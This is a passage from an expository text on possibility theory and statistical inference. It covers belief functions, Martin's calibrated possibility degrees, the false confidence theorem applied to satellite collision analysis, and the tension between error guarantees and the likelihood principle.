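Smets's model combines the witnesses' masses before converting them to betting rates. For two witnesses who say "on", this gives a mass of 0.84 for "on" and 0.16 for no information, and then a betting rate of 0.92. Each witness alone would justify a betting rate of 0.8. Multiplying the two sets of betting rates and rescaling gives 0.94, the same as Bayes' rule with equal priors. This second calculation treats the even split of each witness's no-information mass as evidence and counts it twice.

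Splitting mass equally makes the betting rates depend on wording again. If the technician lists two varieties of fault b separately, the betting rate for a falls from 0.77 to 0.72, although the belief in a stays at 0.6. The transferable belief model improves on a uniform prior because the wording affects only the bets, but a person who has to act still has to choose how to list the faults.

As mentioned earlier, Dubois and colleagues showed that the least committed belief function behind a given set of bets is always consonant. With betting rates of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, we can find it by putting as much mass as possible on the largest sets:

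- **{a, b, c}.** This set contributes equally to all three rates. The rate for c is 0.1, so the set can have a mass of at most 0.3.
- **{a, b}.** The first set has supplied 0.1 of b's rate of 0.2. This set can supply the other 0.1 if it has mass 0.2.
- **{a}.** The remaining mass is 0.5.

These masses give degrees of 1, 0.5 and 0.3, the same as the earlier formula. Ordinary bets can therefore give possibility degrees a meaning without separate buying and selling prices.

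Which belief function is "least committed" again depends on the measure. Masses of 0.4 on {a}, 0.4 on {a, b} and 0.2 on {a, c} lead to the same bets as the consonant belief function, but give "b or c" a plausibility of 0.6 instead of 0.5. By that measure, the consonant belief function is more committed. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their other ways of comparing belief functions give no unique answer. They support choosing the consonant one by comparing the average size of the sets, weighted by mass, which is 1.8 for the consonant belief function and 1.6 for the alternative. They prove that the consonant one always has the largest average among belief functions that lead to the same bets.

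### Random fuzzy sets

A possibility measure is a consonant plausibility function, so the measures of possibility theory are a special case of those in the theory of belief functions. Denœux points out that the rules for combining them are not. Combining two consonant belief functions by Dempster's rule usually produces one that is not consonant, as happened with the reports against b and c.

Denœux therefore develops a more general theory from an idea Zadeh sketched as "evidence of the second kind". As with a belief function, the evidence has several interpretations, each with a probability, but each interpretation gives a possibility distribution, or fuzzy set, instead of a plain set of states. The theory reduces to possibility theory when there is only one interpretation, and to the theory of belief functions when every possibility degree is 0 or 1.

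Suppose a colleague says that a repair took "about three hours", which makes three hours fully possible and four hours possible to degree 0.5. There is a 0.6 chance that the colleague was there and a 0.4 chance that the statement is worthless, which would leave every duration fully possible. The plausibility of four hours is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. The model represents the statement's vagueness with degrees of possibility and its unreliability with probabilities.

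This also resolves the difficulty that led Shafer to abandon the consonant belief function based on likelihood. Denœux treats the relative likelihoods as a single fuzzy set instead of a series of nested sets with masses. Multiplying and rescaling the results from separate samples then combines them correctly, and adding a prior still gives the Bayesian posterior.

However, the result now depends on the kind of evidence as well as its degrees. If the reports against b and c are fuzzy sets, their product gives a necessity of 0.6. If they are plain statements that may be unreliable, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.36. The user must therefore know whether a degree of 0.4 came from a vague report or an unreliable one.

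## Whether possibility degrees can be trusted over repeated data

When degrees of possibility come from an experiment, we can ask how often the true candidate would get a low degree if we repeated the experiment many times. In 1969 Allan Birnbaum published an example in which relative likelihood performs as badly as possible. Walley (2002), in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, gives a simplified version, which we can picture as a display that shows a whole number from 1 to 100. Under candidate 0, all the numbers are equally probable. Under each of the other 100 candidates, the display is stuck on one number, so under candidate 37 it always shows 37.

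Suppose the display shows 37. This reading has probability 1 under candidate 37, 0.01 under candidate 0, and 0 under all the others. The relative likelihood of candidate 0 is therefore 0.01, as it would be for any other number. If the display is random, the true candidate gets a degree of 0.01 every time, and the false claim that the display is stuck gets a necessity of 0.99.

A defender of relative likelihood can reply that 37 is 100 times as probable under candidate 37 as under candidate 0. A Bayesian would agree, but might have given prior probability 1/2 to a random display and 1/200 to each stuck number. After the observation, candidates 0 and 37 would each have probability 1/2, because the prior exactly cancels the ratio of 100. Relative likelihood has no prior and can't make this correction, even though candidate 37 stands out from the other 99 stuck numbers only because 37 was displayed.

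### Validity

A method of assigning degrees is valid if, whichever candidate is true, that candidate gets a degree of at most δ in no more than a fraction δ of repetitions. This must hold for every δ between 0 and 1. Relative likelihood fails in Birnbaum's example because the true candidate can get a degree of 0.01 in all repetitions, while validity allows this in at most 1% of them.

A true hypothesis contains the true candidate, so its possibility is at least as high as that candidate's. Validity therefore holds for all true hypotheses at once, including any that someone picks after seeing the data. It also limits how often false hypotheses get high necessity. A false hypothesis can have a necessity of 0.95 or more only if its opposite, which is true, has a possibility of at most 0.05, and this happens in at most 5% of repetitions.

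Relative likelihood can also be too cautious. Suppose we measure several unknown quantities once each, with normally distributed errors of known size. The table shows how often the true values, taken together, have a relative likelihood of 0.05 or less:

| Number of unknown quantities | Share of repetitions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 10 | 82% |

A relative likelihood of 0.05 is strong evidence against a candidate when there is one unknown, but when there are ten, the true candidate often has a relative likelihood that low. This is why Raner says that relative likelihood lacks a standard scale across problems.

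### Martin's construction

The statistician Ryan Martin uses relative likelihood only to rank the candidates and then puts the ranking on a common scale. The construction has two steps:

1. Calculate each candidate's relative likelihood from the observed data.
2. Replace it with the probability, if that candidate were true, of getting data that fit the candidate at least as poorly.

In symbols, if R(x, θ) is the relative likelihood of candidate θ given data x, the calibrated degree is

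π(θ) = P(R(X, θ) ≤ R(x, θ) given θ)

where X stands for the data that a repetition would produce. The second step applies the idea behind Hose and Hanss's transformation to the data that each candidate predicts.

In the example of the coin that landed heads 7 times in 10 tosses, the possible chances of heads are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The fair coin's relative likelihood is 0.58. Only 4, 5 or 6 heads would fit the fair coin better. A fair coin produces one of these results with probability 0.66, so its calibrated degree is 0.34. The 0.3 coin would fit at least this poorly only if it gave 7 or more heads, which has probability 0.011, so its degree is 0.011. The 0.8 coin fits best, so its degree is 1.

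The construction is valid because each candidate's degree is calculated from how the data would vary over repetitions if that candidate were true. If the coin is fair, its degree is 0.05 or less only when the number of heads is among the worst-fitting results, which have a total probability of at most 0.05. The degrees need no rescaling because the best-fitting candidate always has a relative likelihood of 1 and therefore a calibrated degree of 1.

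Martin and Chuanhai Liu published an earlier version of this approach in 2013, under the name "inferential models". According to *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression* (2025), it was the first method proven to avoid false confidence, a problem that affects every method that gives probabilities.

In Birnbaum's example, candidate 0 has a relative likelihood of 0.01 whatever the display shows. A fit at least that poor is therefore certain, so its calibrated degree is 1. Candidate 37 also gets 1, and the other 99 candidates get 0. No valid method can do much better. It can give candidate 0 a degree of 0.05 or less for at most five of the hundred numbers, since otherwise a random display would show one of those numbers more than 5% of the time.

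Calibration can also lower a degree. Suppose a single measurement of an unknown quantity gives 7, and the error is normal with variance 1:

| Candidate value | Relative likelihood | Calibrated degree |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 0.14 | 0.046 |

If the true value is 8, the measurement misses it by at least 1 with probability 0.32.

### P-values and confidence sets

The figure 0.32 is the p-value for testing whether the true value is 8. A p-value is the probability, if a hypothesis is true, of getting data at least as unfavourable to it as the data observed. The α-cuts are confidence sets. The 0.05-cut, from 5.04 to 8.96, is the usual 95% confidence interval, and intervals constructed this way contain the true value in 95% of repetitions.

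Martin argues that textbooks cause confusion by warning that a p-value is not the probability of the hypothesis without saying what else it might be. Martin interprets it as the hypothesis's possibility given the data. This explains why a low p-value counts against a hypothesis but a high one does not support it. For example, "the value is 7" has possibility 1 but necessity 0, because values arbitrarily close to 7 have possibilities arbitrarily close to 1.

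The maximum rule extends the degrees to other hypotheses. "The value is at least 8" has possibility 0.32, the degree of its most possible member. A test designed for this hypothesis alone would give 0.16, since it would count only measurements that fall too low. The maximum rule gives a higher number because it uses the same degrees for every hypothesis.

Martin also proves that for every test or confidence set procedure with a guaranteed error rate, there is a valid possibility measure that yields a procedure at least as good. Frequentists can therefore adopt possibility measures without giving up any of their guarantees. But the result also means that they don't need possibility theory to get those guarantees. Possibility theory adds a single set of degrees that a person can use to assess any hypothesis while keeping the guarantee.

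### The false confidence theorem

Probability distributions cannot offer the same guarantee for every hypothesis. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (Michael Balch, Ryan Martin and Scott Ferson, 2017; journal version 2019) proves this for any method that turns data into a probability distribution with a density over the candidates. With any such method, some false hypothesis will get more than 95% probability in more than 99% of repetitions, and the same holds for any other pair of percentages below 100%.

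The proof uses a small interval around the true value. Suppose the true value is 5, and we measure it with a normal error of variance 1. With a flat prior, which treats all values alike, the Bayesian posterior is a normal distribution with variance 1 centered on the measurement. The interval from 4.99 to 5.01 is so narrow that its posterior probability is at most 0.8%, wherever the measurement falls. The false hypothesis that the value lies outside the interval therefore gets at least 99.2% probability in every repetition.

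A possibility measure avoids this because the possibility of an interval depends on its most possible member, not its width. The narrow interval is therefore at least as possible as the value 5, which it contains. Validity ensures that 5 has a possibility of 0.05 or less in at most 5% of repetitions, so "outside the interval" has a necessity of 0.95 or more in at most 5% of them.

Martin argues in *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (2025) that false confidence also affects hypotheses that are neither extreme nor especially large, so the theorem is more than the unsurprising fact that a tiny region has a low probability. In one simulation, Martin generated 25 data points around a straight line that crosses zero at −3, and repeated this 1,000 times. A Bayesian analysis with a standard default prior often gave high probability to the false hypothesis that the line crosses zero to the right of −1.

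The theorem establishes only that affected hypotheses exist. *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (Martin, 2024) gives a partial answer to which ones they are. Martin currently conjectures that the problem tends to arise with non-linear functions of the unknowns. Examples are the distance between two objects and the point where a line crosses zero, which depends on the ratio of two unknowns.

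### Satellites on a collision course

Balch and colleagues wanted to explain why poorer tracking data seemed to make satellite collisions less likely. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, analyse a simplified two-dimensional case. Two satellites collide if they pass within 2 units (say, metres) of each other. An operator starts from a flat prior and measures their relative position along each axis, with independent normal errors.

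The operator's probability of a collision is highest when the measured distance is zero. Even then, it falls quickly as the errors grow:

| Standard deviation of each error | Highest collision probability that any measurement can give |
|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.86 |
| 2.5 m | 0.27 |
| 6.25 m | 0.05 |
| 20 m | 0.005 |

In the last row, the errors are ten times the collision distance, and the operator will be at least 99.5% confident of safety whatever the measurement, even if the satellites are about to collide. This happens because the flat prior spreads probability evenly over the plane, and only a tiny part of the plane lies within 2 metres of any point. When the data are poor, the posterior stays close to the prior.

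Cunen and colleagues take a case in which the true distance is 1.99 metres, so the satellites will barely collide. The errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 metres, and the measured distance is 5 metres. The Bayesian probability of no collision is 0.95, and the 90% interval for the distance, from 2.01 to 9.57 metres, narrowly excludes the true distance.

They prefer a confidence distribution, which is a probability distribution constructed so that its intervals contain the true value at their stated rate. If the true distance were exactly 2 metres, the measured distance would be at least 5 metres in 22% of repetitions. They therefore give "no collision" a confidence of 0.78, and their 90% interval runs from 0 to 8.63 metres. A collision then has possibility 0.22, and "no collision" has necessity 0.78. When the satellites are on a collision course, this method gives "no collision" more than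 95% confidence at most 5% of the time.

However, a confidence distribution is still a probability distribution, so the theorem applies to hypotheses such as "the distance is not within a centimetre of 1.99 metres". Cunen and colleagues claim only that it is free of false confidence "at least with respect to all interval statements". They also warn that we cannot derive the confidence distribution for the distance from those for the two coordinates. We have to go back to the data and work out how the measured distance would vary.

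Balch and colleagues' own remedy is to draw a region around each satellite's estimated position that extends four standard deviations in every direction, and to act whenever two regions overlap. In three dimensions, such a region fails to contain its satellite with probability 0.113%. Two satellites can collide without their regions overlapping only if at least one satellite is outside its region, so the operator would overlook at most 0.227% of collisions.

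### Bayesian replies

*The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the low collision probability on the grounds that satellite collisions are rare, so someone who knows nothing about a given pair should expect the two to miss each other. The post compares the theorem's proof to drawing a small circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, it would have been correct to assign a probability near 1 to the bullet landing outside that circle.

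*Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) states the reply more formally. Bayesian conclusions are reliable on average if the true values follow the prior distribution. The theorem instead fixes the true value, which is equivalent to drawing it from a prior with all its probability on that value. Any prior that spreads its probability more widely is then wrong, and the guarantee of average reliability no longer holds.

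Both replies correctly describe what a posterior probability guarantees. If satellite pairs really are spread evenly, 0.3% of the pairs that the operator gives a 0.3% collision probability will collide. This guarantee holds over the whole population of pairs, whereas validity applies to the pairs that are going to collide, however few there are.

Protecting those few pairs produces many false warnings. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 20 metres, and the operator warns of a collision whenever its calibrated possibility is above 0.05, which happens when the measured distance is below about 49 metres. The operator will catch about 95% of collisions, but if the pairs are spread evenly, only about one warning in 600 will be correct.

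A Bayesian can also issue warnings at a much lower probability than 5%. With these errors, warning whenever the probability exceeds 0.025% gives almost the same warnings as the calibrated rule. But if the errors grow beyond about 90 metres, no measurement can produce a probability that high, so the warnings stop, while the calibrated rule would still warn at distances up to about 220 metres. A Bayesian might defend the lack of warnings by saying that with such poor data, each manoeuvre prevents too few collisions to be worth the fuel. This argument is reasonable if the even spread reflects real knowledge about orbits, but not if the operator chose it for lack of anything better.

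Some Bayesians share this worry about default priors. Before the theorem appeared, Gelman (2015) complained that probabilities derived from noninformative priors "tend to be too strong". Gelman objects to the choice of prior, whereas *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) attributes the problem to additivity itself. It argues that every prior probability distribution is informative because its probabilities add up, so none can represent ignorance. The two diagnoses agree about the satellites, where a better prior would help, but the theorem applies to that prior too.

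Cunen and colleagues report that experienced analysts already work around the problem. They use a high collision probability to identify dangerous encounters but do not treat a low one as a guarantee of safety.

### How informative valid degrees can be

Validity alone is easy to achieve. A method that gives every candidate degree 1, regardless of the data, is valid but uninformative. A useful method must also give low degrees to candidates far from the truth.

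Martin and Jonathan Williams (2025) proved a possibilistic Bernstein–von Mises theorem for calibrated degrees. Under the usual regularity conditions, the degrees approach, as the sample grows, those that the optimal transformation gives for a normal distribution. That distribution's variance is the Cramér–Rao bound, the standard benchmark for how precise an estimate can be. Exact validity therefore does not reduce precision once there are enough data. Hieu and colleagues' theorem, mentioned earlier, concerned the possibilistic Bayes' rule, which does not calibrate its results.

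The theorem also lets us approximate the degrees quickly by calibrating the relative likelihood as if the data were normal. Suppose the coin's chance of heads can be any number from 0 to 1. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the exact degree of a fair coin is 0.34, and the approximation gives 0.20. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the exact degree of a 0.6 chance of heads is 0.042, and the approximation gives 0.038. With small samples, the approximation can therefore lose much of the protection that calibration is meant to provide.

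Martin and Williams's theorem does not rank valid methods when samples are small. Statisticians had mostly compared such methods by plots or by average interval length at a single confidence level. Raner proposes a comparison that covers all levels at once. We choose a penalty, find its upper expected value under the possibility measure, and average the result over repeated data. If the penalty is the length of the α-cuts, this gives the average area under the possibility distribution. For a single normal measurement with variance 1, the area is 1.60 for the calibrated degrees and 2.51 for relative likelihood, which is also valid here but less informative.

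Raner proves that when the penalty depends only on distance from the truth and increases with it, no valid method for normal measurements has a lower worst-case average penalty than the calibrated degrees. For the rate of an exponential distribution, Raner finds that ranking by likelihood does better than using intervals that extend by the same factor above and below the estimate. The size of this advantage depends on the penalty, and the advantage disappears as the sample grows.

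The choice of method matters more when the question concerns only one feature of the unknowns. The satellite operator wants to know the distance but has to estimate two coordinates. There are two general ways to proceed:

- **Extension.** We calibrate the degrees of all possible positions, then give each distance the degree of its most possible position. With a measured distance of 5 metres and errors of 2.5 metres, a collision has possibility 0.49.
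- **Profiling.** We first rank the distances, using the highest relative likelihood of any position at each distance, and then calibrate this ranking. A collision now has possibility 0.22, the same as with Cunen and colleagues' method.

Both methods are valid, but profiling is more informative because it calibrates for the question being asked. In Raner's simulations, extension's average penalty was about 1.54 times profiling's for the mean of 15 normal observations with unknown variance. For the mean of 20 observations from a gamma distribution, which describes skewed positive quantities, the ratio was between 1.27 and 1.32. However, Martin warns that profiling becomes less efficient as the number of additional unknowns grows, because the best-fitting value can be far from the truth.

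Counts and other discrete data pose a further difficulty, because the calibrated degrees jump suddenly between neighbouring candidates. Martin and Patel use the most diffuse member of the credal set as a stand-in for the degrees. They prove that these jumps generally force it to put positive probability on certain single values, which depend on the data, unlike Bayesian distributions for a continuous unknown. They also show that it nevertheless has an exact guarantee for finite samples and is as efficient as the Bayesian distribution in large samples.

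### The conflict with the likelihood principle

Calibration violates the likelihood principle, under which only the likelihoods matter. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, as mentioned earlier, the relative likelihoods are the same whether the person tossing the coin had planned ten tosses or had planned to stop at the third tail. The calibrated degrees are not:

| Chance of heads | Relative likelihood | Calibrated, ten tosses planned | Calibrated, stopping at the third tail |
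|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fair coin's degree changes because the two plans allow different results. With ten planned tosses, three heads would have fitted the fair coin worse than seven did, and this counts towards its degree of 0.34. Under the other plan, the experiment could have lasted any number of tosses from three upwards, so the list of poorly fitting results is different.

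It seems odd that the tosser's plan for when to stop should affect what ten tosses tell us about a coin. Walley notes that the likelihood principle follows from more basic principles, including coherence, that many people accept. But ignoring the plan lets a determined person mislead us. If every chance of heads is a candidate, someone who keeps tossing a fair coin until the relative likelihood that it is fair falls to 0.05 will eventually succeed, though it may take a very long time. A method that guarantees few errors has to account for this plan or be cautious enough to withstand it.

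Birnbaum concluded that no adequate concept of evidence could satisfy both the likelihood principle and the demand for few errors. Walley disagrees and gives two methods that satisfy both. The first applies Bayes' rule to every prior in a very large set. To form the set, we fix a little less than half of the prior probability and let the rest go anywhere.

In Birnbaum's example, suppose we spread half of the probability evenly over the 101 candidates and leave the other half free. The highest probability candidate 0 can have is 0.505, both before and after the display shows 37, so the observation is no evidence against a random display. Walley's second method uses a normalised likelihood and gives candidate 0 a degree of 1.

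The conflict therefore affects Martin's construction but not every method with guaranteed error rates. Walley's methods have to remain reliable under any stopping plan, and Walley acknowledges that they are conservative and have relatively low power, so they often fail to reject false hypotheses. More powerful methods are possible but require some assumptions about how the data arose.

### The need for a full sampling model

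Unlike relative likelihood, calibration depends on the probabilities of data that we did not observe. For the ten tosses, we cannot tell whether the fair coin's degree should be 0.34 or 0.21 unless we know when the tosser planned to stop. Calibration can also require much more computation, since the direct approach is to simulate many data sets under each candidate.

Ruling out candidates also requires the full model. Suppose the 0.8 coin was in the locked drawer and ten tosses were planned. Dividing the remaining calibrated degrees, 0.011 and 0.34, by the larger one gives 0.031 and 1. These degrees are still valid, because the division never lowers a degree. But repeating both steps of the construction with only the two remaining coins gives 0.011 and 1, which rules out more. Dividing by the height is exact for relative likelihoods, but it can be unnecessarily cautious for calibrated degrees.

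Multiplying calibrated degrees from separate experiments is riskier. In each of two independent experiments with continuous data, the true candidate has a degree of 0.05 or less 5% of the time, but the product of its two degrees is 0.05 or less about 20% of the time. Rescaling can raise the product, but the rescaling rule isn't designed to restore the guarantee. Multiplying the relative likelihoods and then calibrating the result is safe.

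When no model gives the probability of every possible result, Martin suggests replacing the unknown distribution with the observed data and simulating repetitions by drawing from those data at random. This technique is called the bootstrap. The guarantee then holds only approximately, but the approximation improves as the sample grows.

For prediction, Martin shows that the same two steps lead to conformal prediction, a popular machine learning method that is valid whatever the distribution, provided that the order of the observations carries no information. Suppose four repairs took 2, 2.5, 3.5 and 4 hours, and we want the possibility that the next takes 6 hours. We add 6 to the list and measure how far each of the five times lies from the average of the other four. The distance is 3 hours for the new time and at most 2 hours for the others. Only the new time itself, one of the five, has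 a distance of at least 3 hours, so its possibility is 1/5. With four earlier repairs, no time can get a degree below 1/5, however extreme it is. A degree as low as 0.05 requires at least 19 earlier repairs.
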